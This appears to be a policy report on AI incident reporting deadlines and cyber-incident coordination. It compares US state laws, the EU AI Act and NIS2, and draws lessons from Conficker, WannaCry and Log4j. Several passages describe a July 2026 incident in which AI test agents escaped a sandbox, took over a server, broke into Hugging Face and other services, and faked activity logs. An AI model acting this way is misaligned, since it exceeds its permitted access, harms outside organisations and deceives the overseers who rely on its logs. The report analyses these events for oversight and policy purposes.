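Coordination is easier when the person who finds a danger can choose when to reveal it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography bases encryption and signatures on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because it is meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

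The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than the exponential growth that cryptographers rely on. If it had applied to the new American standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, organisations that had just begun to install them would have had to reconsider using them.

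*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concludes that the attack breaks neither standard. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advises organisations to continue their move to quantum-resistant methods. It almost certainly saw Anthropic's four papers in advance, because the assessment dates from November and Anthropic published on the last day of that month, which would have left at most a day to evaluate them. A computer had already checked the proofs, so the cryptographers could concentrate on what the results meant for real systems.

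It is less clear whether governments had the same notice. NIST, which is responsible for the two standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, 2026). Three days is quick for a standards agency, so its staff might have read the papers beforehand, but it would also have been enough time to study the panel's assessment and agree with it.

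In the same week, American officials urged organisations to replace their current encryption sooner because of unpublished discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". This caused some confusion. The NCSC confirmed that the discoveries concern cryptography now in use and are separate from Anthropic's lattice results, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The American and British governments clearly knew of the discoveries before the public did, and could warn people to prepare while withholding the details an attacker would need.

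An organisation that read both sets of news might still have wondered whether to hurry towards lattice cryptography or wait. The panel, NIST and NCSC gave compatible answers within days, and nobody is known to have been harmed in the meantime. They had those days because a mathematical result does no harm until someone uses it, whereas the agents inside Hugging Face were spreading before anyone there had reacted.

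## Do incident-reporting laws give warning in time?

The public learned of the July 2026 attacks because the companies involved chose to disclose them. Incident-reporting laws instead require someone to tell an authority about a serious event by a deadline. California already had such a law in July, but its officials later said the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

### The legal deadlines

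The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the reporting deadlines for American developers come from three states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, define a reportable incident the same way but allow less time to report it. All three apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

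The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, sets specific deadlines in days. Among European cyber laws, NIS2 covers organisations that suffer an incident, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that make software and connected devices.

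| Law | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Who reports | To whom | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any appropriate authority | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Determining that an incident has occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notice as in California | 1 January 2027 |
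| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | Frontier developer | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general; 24-hour notice as in California | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | No precise moment | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
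| EU code of practice | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | Developers that signed | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| NIS2 | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that | Becoming aware of a significant incident | The affected organisation, if it is in a covered sector | National CSIRT or other authority | October 2024, through national laws |
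| Cyber Resilience Act | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report later | Becoming aware of an exploited flaw in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | The manufacturer | A national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | September 2026 |

The Illinois starting date comes from BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. Some of the state's other requirements, including independent audits, begin a year later.

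The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. Under California's law, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident, and it could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. That argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the deadline. Under all three laws, though, the deadline doesn't start until the developer knows something about the incident. Under NIS2 the victim reports, and in July the victim knew before the developer did.

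The 24-hour rule in the state laws covers fewer emergencies than it appears to, because it applies only once an event qualifies as a "critical safety incident". In most cases that means someone has already died or been injured. A developer that realised its agent was about to interfere with a hospital's equipment might have no duty under these laws to tell anyone until a patient was harmed, though it would probably call someone anyway. The rule also leaves the developer to choose which authority to tell, and doesn't name CISA or any other national body.

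The New York and Illinois laws add named contacts at large developers, which were missing in July. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give the state the names and details of a main contact and two substitutes. The main contact has to answer enquiries about the law from the state office or other government bodies. Neither law requires that person to be reachable at night, and the states won't publish the details, so a victim couldn't look them up. But a state official could pass on a question from CISA, and the New York State Senate gave the office power to make further rules, including on plans for sharing information. Asking for a telephone number that someone answers at any hour would be a small addition.

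### Why the attack on Hugging Face did not count

Four kinds of event qualify as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
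- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in July and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported the remark in September, along with a statement from Cal OES that the law wasn't meant to require reports of every cyber incident at an AI company.

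Snow's conclusion is defensible, though the case is less clear-cut than it sounds. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined the deception clause and found it uncertain whether the incident met each of its requirements. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it wasn't yet public whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI was running a test, but had designed it to measure hacking, not deception. The last requirement was the hardest to meet, because stealing benchmark answers is far from causing mass casualties.

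Some press accounts overstate the scope of the exclusion for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and only under the fourth heading. If the agents had injured someone, the exclusion would not have applied, even though OpenAI was testing them.

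The evidence of deception has also become stronger since Arnold and Llerena wrote. METR's review, published in late August after Snow had spoken, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. The remaining question is catastrophic risk, which by definition includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, if the possible harm is large enough. One could argue that a system that does both without instruction has shown an increased risk of doing so on a larger scale. A lawyer for the developer could just as easily argue the opposite, and the developer decides whether to file.

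Legislators deliberately narrowed SB 53's reporting requirements. A 2025 California State Assembly analysis records that amendments cut back some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". As a result, if a thief copies a model's weights, the developer doesn't have to report it under the first heading until someone dies or is injured, which is far too late for a round-the-clock watch to act on the theft.

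### What California does with a report

Developers file SB 53 reports through a secure online portal, which they reach from the Cal OES page for the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), the state's cyber defence body. The Office of the Governor of California (2026) describes the centre as the hub for threat intelligence, incident coordination and support to operators of critical infrastructure. Few places formally link AI reporting to a cyber responder in this way. New York, for example, will send its reports to a financial regulator.

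It is less clear how much the link helps. Cal OES must review the reports it receives from developers, but the law sets no deadline. After "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets and security, it may then pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't have to. The list doesn't include victims or other companies. An analyst at Cal-CSIC might well recognise an attack that the centre had already seen from the victim's side, but no public procedure describes how that would happen.

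Cal-CSIC's page doesn't list the portal's hours or who reads reports when they arrive. There is no public evidence that a report filed on a Saturday night would reach anyone before Monday. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, listed how to triage AI incident information among the choices California still had to make in November, ten months after the law took effect.

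Members of the public can also use the portal, so Hugging Face could in principle have reported the break-in itself on 13 July. But Cal OES only "may" review reports from the public, so it could have ignored the one party that knew about the attack.

It is also not known whether any developer has filed a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027, which should partly answer the question. If the summary contains no incidents, it won't show whether none occurred or whether the statute's definition excluded those that did.

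OpenAI spoke to the authorities in July, though it was not obliged to. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, without giving a date, that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the incident.

### The changes OpenAI asked for

On 3 August, the head of Hugging Face called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make its AI safety law, SB 53, stricter. OpenAI had opposed the state's first attempt at a safety law and had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major developer to ask for a stricter SB 53.

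OpenAI wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or under evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development. The attack on Hugging Face would easily fit that definition, without anyone having to show deception or a risk of 50 casualties.

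The monitoring requirement is the more useful half of the proposal for a round-the-clock watch, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Accounts of the proposal don't mention any change to the 15-day reporting deadline.

There are reasons to be wary of OpenAI's request for more regulation from California. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the extra costs would fall hardest on smaller developers and could protect OpenAI's lead, though he conceded that the safeguards might also be needed. OpenAI itself had used the argument about small companies a year earlier, when it wanted fewer rules (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, found the company's account of its past support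 "a little funny" but welcomed the specific request, because policymakers are still getting used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release.

OpenAI's proposal seems to have come too late. California's legislature finished its session on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's post, and there is no public evidence that lawmakers adopted the changes. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights new laws on children's safety, data brokers and independent AI audits, but lists no amendment to SB 53 among its main points. Any new version of the proposal will have to wait for the next session. At an oversight hearing on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills when the legislature returned, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

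### Applying the deadlines to July

The table below shows what the latest date for a first notice would have been if every law in the first table had been in force in July 2026 and had covered the attacks. The date depends on which event the time limit runs from. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the 72-hour limit comes from New York and Illinois, the five-day limit from the EU code, and the 15-day limit from California. A 24-hour limit would have applied to them only if lives were at risk. For Hugging Face, the 24-hour and 72-hour limits are the two steps in NIS2.

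| What started the clock | 24 hours | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July: OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server | 6 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 13 July: Hugging Face detects the break-in | 14 July | 16 July | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 19 July: OpenAI receives its decisive alert | 20 July | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| 24 July: Anthropic identifies its three incidents | 25 July | 27 July | 29 July | 8 August |

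OpenAI's reporting deadline would most naturally run from 19 July, or from 20 July if it starts only once OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was the target. By 19 July the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for six days, so even a 24-hour notice would have arrived a week too late to help contain the break-in. OpenAI also told Hugging Face directly on 20 July, before New York's deadline and two weeks before California's. A shorter deadline measured from 19 July would therefore have changed very little for Hugging Face.

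A report on 22 July might have helped the four other services whose accounts the agents had entered, because an official who read it could have asked who else was affected. But none of the three state laws requires the developer or the state to tell victims anything. Data-breach laws might, depending on what the agents took.

In the 5 July row, OpenAI's responders already knew that agents had seized control of a server they were not supposed to control. If that had counted as an incident, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before Hugging Face's credentials leaked. The report would probably have done little good, because it would have described a problem on OpenAI's own network and gone to an office with no power under the RAISE Act to stop the tests. The duty to file it might have helped more, because someone senior would have had to decide within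 three days whether the takeover was reportable, and might have learned in the process about the message board that other staff had seen in May and June.

California's 15 days from the same event would have run out on 20 July, the day the two companies found the link by themselves.

The Hugging Face row shows the earliest notice that anyone outside OpenAI could realistically have sent. It is uncertain whether NIS2 covers Hugging Face, which has offices in Paris and New York. If it does, Hugging Face should have notified a national CSIRT by Tuesday 14 July, five days before OpenAI's alert. That would have been in time, but the CSIRT, like CISA, had no established way to ask every developer about an unknown agent, so it couldn't have used the warning.

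The 72-hour limit would have required Anthropic to report by 27 July, the day it voluntarily notified Irregular and the victims. No limit could have helped before the company knew that anything was wrong. AISI would have had no duty to report under the state laws, because it tests frontier models but doesn't train them. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to report AISI's incident because it involved their models, but only after AISI had told them about it.

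The Cyber Resilience Act would have placed the duty to report on a different company, JFrog. JFrog learned on 6 July about the flaw in Artifactory that the agents had exploited, so an early warning would have been due on 7 July. But the Act's reporting rules didn't apply until September, and even if they had applied in July, they might not have covered this flaw. The Act defines an "actively exploited" flaw as one that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission, and the drafters probably didn't consider whether an AI agent that nobody told to attack is a malicious actor.

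### Are short deadlines worth having?

The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines will lead companies to send in reports that turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. The company did not find the last running copy of the models involved until late July, and its first public statement left out the four other services. An attempt at a full account on the third day would have been incomplete and perhaps misleading.

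The state laws, however, require a report to contain only the date, a short plain statement of what happened, whether it involved internal use of the model, and the reasons the incident qualifies. The developer can amend it later. The first three items are easy to supply within an hour, but the reasons take longer because someone has to judge whether a model practised deception and whether this increased the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that reporting is meant to produce the information needed for such judgments, so it makes little sense to demand them first. If a 72-hour report is unreliable, that is due more to the laws' definition of an incident than to the deadline.

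European cyber law deals with the problem by splitting the report into stages. Under NIS2, the early warning at 24 hours only has to state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. In the notice at 72 hours, the organisation can correct that warning, and it adds a first assessment of severity and any technical traces. It does not have to explain the cause until the final report, a month later.

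Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach for AI, with a simple notice first and the details later when a fast report would interfere with containing the incident. They add that many events, including ones like the attack on Hugging Face, could be reported on more relaxed timelines. That view was reasonable in July, when the attack looked finished, but it looks weaker now. The agents kept attacking OpenAI's network for six days after Hugging Face had removed them, and a developer in the middle of an incident often can't tell whether it is over.

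The two-step model has drawbacks too. Even a three-line notice takes someone's attention during the worst hours of an incident, and a low threshold would overwhelm the people who read the notices with false alarms. A workable trigger would be narrower, requiring a notice only when an agent has touched a system that belongs to someone else or the developer can't rule that out. OpenAI's proposed definition is close to this.

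NIS2 also has a requirement that is less noticed than its deadlines: the CSIRT or authority that receives an early warning must reply, within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks for it, advice on what to do. No American state law requires a reply. For a company in Hugging Face's position, the reply would be the useful part of reporting, but whether it came on a Sunday would depend on who was on duty at the CSIRT.

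## What has worked and failed in coordinating cyber incidents?

The CSIRTs that receive warnings under NIS2 originated in the response to an experiment that went out of control in 1988. Since then, official reviewers and participants have written detailed accounts of several large emergencies, including who couldn't reach whom and what people did instead.

### The worms of 1988 and 1989

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. It copied itself much faster than he had intended and slowed or crashed computers across the internet, which then connected only about 60,000 machines. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it. But the worm had clogged the network, and the message arrived too late to help, according to the court that later heard his appeal.

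Within weeks of the Morris worm, Carnegie Mellon University set up CERT/CC, the first computer emergency response team. The US Department of Energy started its own team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on 1 February 1989. The laboratory says the department chose it because its staff had shown expertise in responding to the worm.

In under two years, the response community grew from almost no teams to several, each with its own funding and its own users to look after. Differences in language, time zone and technical conventions made it hard for them to work together, according to a history by FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. In October 1989 another worm, the "Wank worm", made the problem obvious, and the teams founded FIRST the following year.

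CERT/CC's founders expected theirs to be one of many teams and knew that something would have to connect them, according to Communications of the ACM, which at one point counted 313 FIRST teams in 68 countries. As it grew, the tight-knit community struggled to keep up with attacks but could not easily trust newcomers to the field, according to *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020).

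### Conficker and the volunteers

In November 2008, a worm called Conficker began to spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix four weeks earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. On 20 November, a monitoring system run by the research institute SRI International recorded break-in attempts from about 3,000 infected computers an hour. By nine the next morning, the number was 115,000.

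Each computer infected by the worm checked 250 internet domains a day for instructions. The worm used a formula to generate a new list of domains every day, and its author needed to register only one of them to send orders to millions of machines. To prevent this, defenders had to work out the formula and register or block every domain first. The security company FireEye had tried this against a different network of infected computers in late 2008. It stopped after about two weeks because the work had become too expensive, and the criminals regained control.

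The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the Department of Homeland Security, describes how a larger coalition formed. In late January 2009, Microsoft asked Neustar, the company that ran the .biz domains, for help. Neustar asked ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed. Competing antivirus companies, the operators of .com and other large domains, and academic researchers joined in. Much of the core group met in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February, at a conference that was taking place anyway.

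The companies fighting the Conficker worm wanted to stop it, but they also wanted good publicity and access to data, and they feared being left out. Many of the people involved already knew one another, which helped. The companies stored data about infected machines at Georgia Tech, a university that competed with none of them. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, a set of slides from June 2009, calls trust critical.

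When the group announced itself on 12 February, about 12 weeks after the Conficker worm appeared, it had already registered every domain the worm would generate for the next ten days. The worm's author soon released a version that would generate 50,000 domains a day from 1 April, spread across more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to get those countries' domain operators to help. ICANN had never tried to reach all of them in an emergency and had to use whatever contacts it could find. Some operators wanted a court order before they would block a domain that someone already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked every domain.

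The defence was only partly successful. In March, human error had left two or three domains unregistered (the Rendon Group gives both figures), and some infected machines used them to upgrade to the new version. A week after the April deadline, the author sent out another version through direct connections between infected machines, which didn't depend on domains, and used it to spread spam software and fake security warnings. At least five million computers stayed infected. Nobody identified the author, despite a $250,000 reward from Microsoft. The Rendon Group acknowledges that the author did not seem to try very hard, so it is hard to know how well the defence would have worked against someone more determined.

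Participants were scathing about the American government's role, which one described as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Researchers had recognised the threat by December or January, but members of US-CERT, the government's emergency team at the time, joined the group's mailing list only in mid-March. The group gave officials information but rarely received any in return. Some members discovered that officials had presented their research word for word in classified briefings without crediting them.

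This account gives the working group's side, because the Rendon Group interviewed 15 of its members. The government did contribute indirectly by funding SRI's analysis of the worm, which the group relied on. But President Obama also called the response disorganised, which the group took as criticism of the government. Members disagreed about what they wanted from officials instead. Some thought American leadership would have made it harder to work with other countries such as China, whose authorities had blocked the .cn domains promptly once a public holiday was over.

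The work was also exhausting the group's members, many of whom had other full-time jobs and did it at night and at weekends. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller ones, which most members wished it had done earlier. Several thought that two or three paid staff could have prevented some of the mistakes. When asked whether the community could have handled two such threats at once, one member replied "no chance". Another believed that Zeus, a different family of malicious software, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

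### WannaCry on a Friday

WannaCry, which locked the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom, broke out on Friday 12 May 2017. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services, and infected 595 GP practices. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, reports an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

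The WannaCry attack began in the morning. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm and began running the response through its emergency plans at 6:45 pm. That evening, a private security researcher stopped the worm. Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a web domain that nobody owned, and it did nothing further if it got an answer. The researcher registered the domain to study the worm, without knowing that this would stop it.

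The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack, with roles for national and local bodies, but it had not tested the plan locally. When the attack came, it wasn't immediately clear who should lead the response. Some trusts reported it to NHS England, others to the health service's IT body, NHS Digital, and others to the local police. Trusts also received advice from several sources.

Of the 80 trusts, 46 were not locked out of any computers. They had problems for other reasons, in particular because trusts shut down email and other systems themselves when central advice did not reach them early enough. This was a sensible precaution for a hospital that didn't know what was happening, but it cut trusts off from the national bodies that were trying to email them. A clear instruction at midday might have spared many of them this disruption.

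People found ways around this. Officials telephoned the trusts' chief executives, and frontline staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. The National Audit Office heard that WhatsApp worked well, although it wasn't an official channel. NHS England's IT team had no on-call arrangements, and its staff came in voluntarily. The timing was lucky in one respect, because most GP practices close at weekends, which gave the NHS two days to prepare for Monday.

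An earlier alert would not have solved everything. In March and April, NHS Digital had told trusts to install the patch that would have protected them, but it could not make them do so, and the department had no formal way of checking whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed. A round-the-clock watch for AI incidents would have the same weakness if it only sent warnings and the recipients had no duty to act.

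### Log4j and the private warning

Log4j is free software that records what other programs do. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in it. An attacker could take over a computer just by getting Log4j to record specially written text.

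The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces who knew about the flaw and when. The US government set up the board, which included officials and industry experts, to investigate major cyber incidents.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 24 November | The Alibaba engineer reports the flaw to Apache by email |
| 29 November | Apache's volunteers begin to review a repair, in public |
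| 1 December | Someone starts using the flaw, apparently as a test; this is the earliest known use |
| 6 December | Apache posts a trial version of the repair without a security warning |
| Thursday 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw on WeChat; reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
| Friday 10 December | Apache releases the repair; CISA publishes its first statement |
| Monday 13 December | CISA opens an advice website and a public list of affected products; Alibaba notifies a Chinese ministry, according to the Chinese government |
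| Friday 17 December | CISA orders civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks |

For fifteen days, Apache tried to repair the flaw before attackers learned of it. But open-source developers usually work in public, so anyone who studied the code changes could work out what they were meant to fix. The board suspects that the company behind the WeChat post did this, but couldn't confirm it. Many defenders then learned of the flaw from Twitter, and one security executive told the board that nobody in the industry slept that weekend.

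CISA did much better than its predecessor had in 2009. It set up Slack channels for the companies in its recently founded JCDC and for other government agencies. The companies sent it 17 analyses of the threat days before they became public. One JCDC member told the board that useful information flowed both ways, which the Conficker group had wanted but mostly not got.

Nobody had a list of the organisations that used Log4j, so CISA couldn't warn them directly, and many didn't know they used it. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Defenders also struggled to tell attacks from security researchers' scans for vulnerable machines. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders may have mistaken their agents' scan for normal test behaviour.

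By July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, which it found somewhat surprising. It also said that no authoritative source tracked how often attackers had used the flaw. The lack of known significant attacks may be due to a good response, or the flaw may have been less useful to attackers than experts feared.

### The tools that responders now use

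A responder who receives an attacker's network addresses from another organisation needs to know who else may see them. The Traffic Light Protocol uses a label on the message to show this. A British government agency devised the protocol in the early 2000s, and FIRST now maintains it.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Others in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
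| TLP:AMBER | Also the organisation's clients, if they need it to protect themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), the sender chooses the label, and the recipient has to ask before sharing more widely than it allows. The protocol is a convention with no legal force of its own, but it saves people from negotiating terms during an emergency. The choice of label could matter a great deal at night. If Hugging Face had sent its evidence to an AI developer's duty officer under TLP:RED, the officer would have had to ask before passing it to the engineers who knew the model. TLP:AMBER+STRICT would have let the officer share it with them, but not outside the company.

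Directories of contacts address the problem the teams had in 1989. They are hard to keep accurate, though easy to set up. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, studied existing directories and warned that contact details go out of date. It found that a few of the offices that run directories send "ping" tests to measure how long each contact takes to reply.

The UN has a directory through which governments can reach one another about cyber incidents, but it took years to create. A group of government experts first mentioned national contacts for this purpose in 2013, another group proposed a directory in 2015, and the UN launched it on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026). By February 2025, 116 states had joined and the directory held nearly 300 contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025).

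The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs ran its first ping test in June 2024, emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. An official from the office described a second test, in December 2024, as successful. There is no public evidence of what share of contacts replied to either test or how quickly.

Even a perfect result would be little evidence of readiness for a night-time emergency, because someone who read the email the next morning would pass. By then, agents as fast as those inside Hugging Face could have taken over several clusters. A better test for AI incidents would be to phone unannounced at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and measure the time until someone who can halt a model is on the line.

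Some states wanted the directory tested twice a year, according to Digital Watch's *Working paper puts forth initial proposals*. The UN talks ended in July 2025 with a call for regular tests and exercises, but no agreed template for messages between contacts. A more basic limit for AI incidents is that the directory is for governments. States were wary of proposals to include contacts at private companies, and Dominioni gives China and the United States as examples. Most frontier developers are in those two countries.

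Standing groups such as FIRST let people get to know each other before an emergency. The Conficker volunteers valued this, but none of them recommended a permanent organisation to manage every threat, because the next threat would need different people. They preferred small groups that could form quickly and use shared mailing lists, chat rooms and data storage, with a few paid staff to keep track of the work. A single staffed desk with AI specialists on call would work similarly.

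The NHS's experience suggests that exercises should include the likely victims of an incident. National officials had a written plan in 2017, but the local trusts that were attacked had not practised it. An AI exercise that involved only developers and government agencies would leave out the victim, who may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

### How far the comparison with AI incidents holds

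The people fighting Conficker could not switch it off, so they had to block its domains one at a time, with help from more than 100 countries. One person stopped WannaCry with a single domain, but found it by luck. A developer that hosts its own model, however, can switch it off directly. AISI, which was running its agents itself, ended every test within an hour of its alert. When the operator can switch the system off, calling the right engineer may be more useful than assembling a coalition of hundreds.

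Open-weight and stolen models have no such switch. To stop one, defenders would have to persuade the owners of the computers running it to shut it down, possibly in dozens of countries. Conficker is a fairly close precedent, though defenders would mostly be dealing with cloud companies instead of domain operators. Like the domain operators, the cloud companies might ask for a court order.

A small pilot study offers some support for treating the ability to halt a model as a separate need from coordination. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rated what governments might need to do in a range of imagined AI crises. Mobilising government institutions and acting with other countries ranked near the top when the study counted all actions that would help without doing serious harm. When it counted only actions that would stop a crisis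 outright, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployed AI system qualified in 32%, more than any other action.

The same pilot suggests that governments could handle AI-enabled cyberattacks partly with their existing institutions, but that those institutions would help much less if humans lost control of an AI system. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, so a gap in any one of them could ruin the response. These results are very tentative because Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, did the rating themselves, and present the numbers as an illustration of their method.

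AI incidents also differ in who may have caused them. The companies that fought Conficker had a common enemy, and helping made them look good. In July 2026, the organisations that could stop the agents were the ones whose tests had let them loose. Similarly, in 1988 Morris knew how to stop the worm because he had written it, but he had good reason to hide his role, and his advice went out anonymously. A voluntary group can work well when every member gains from speaking up, but a joint watch would also need answers from a developer that would rather stay quiet, so it couldn't rely on goodwill alone.

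Attribution may be much easier with AI incidents than it usually is after a cyberattack, if a watch can get developers to search their logs. OpenAI had the records to identify its own agents and did so about a day after its decisive alert, whereas Conficker's author is still unknown.

Worms can spread faster than any committee can act, but AI agents may adapt faster than worms do. Conficker was spreading out of control within a day, and WannaCry did most of its damage to the NHS before the evening. But a worm keeps doing what its author programmed until the author releases a new version. Conficker's author released one on 16 February 2009, four days after the working group went public, and the Rendon Group calls it an apparent direct challenge to the working group's efforts. An AI agent may try another route within minutes of finding one blocked. The Conficker volunteers liked to decide things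 by consensus, which kept rival companies on board. AI agents could make several more moves before everyone agreed, which strengthens the case for settling triggers in advance.

The lessons about preparation still apply despite these differences. A victim has to know whom to call, and the call has to get through when email is down. Someone has to be assigned to lead, and everyone involved has to have practised the response. Preparation matters more when incidents move quickly. The NHS lost hours working out who was in charge, and an AI agent could do a lot of damage in that time. The case for paid staff is also stronger than in 2009. Volunteers managed to block Conficker's domains because they had weeks to organise, and they were exhausted by the end.

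A watch would also have to take reports from people outside the official response. A private researcher stopped WannaCry, and an engineer at a company that had no part in maintaining Log4j found its flaw and later warned Apache that it was no longer secret. A watch that took calls only from its members would not have heard from either of them, or from the two outsiders who distrusted the agent's code in AISI's incident.

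## What keeps the parties from sharing information quickly?

Even when the right people are in contact, they may be afraid to share what they know. Companies worry about lawsuits, regulators and rivals, and officials worry about revealing secrets. No public evidence shows that legal advice caused any of the delays in July 2026, though some remain unexplained, such as the three days Anthropic took to notify the victims. Most of the evidence about these barriers comes from industry representatives, who have an interest in winning more legal protection.

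### The council that closed

From 2006, American officials and infrastructure operators discussed sensitive security problems in private through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Trump administration abolished it in March 2025. The Department of Homeland Security established its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), on 1 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

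Several industry representatives said their sectors stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government after CIPAC ended, according to Smart Cities Dive. They also complain that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says industry valued these protections most, because they let executives discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure.

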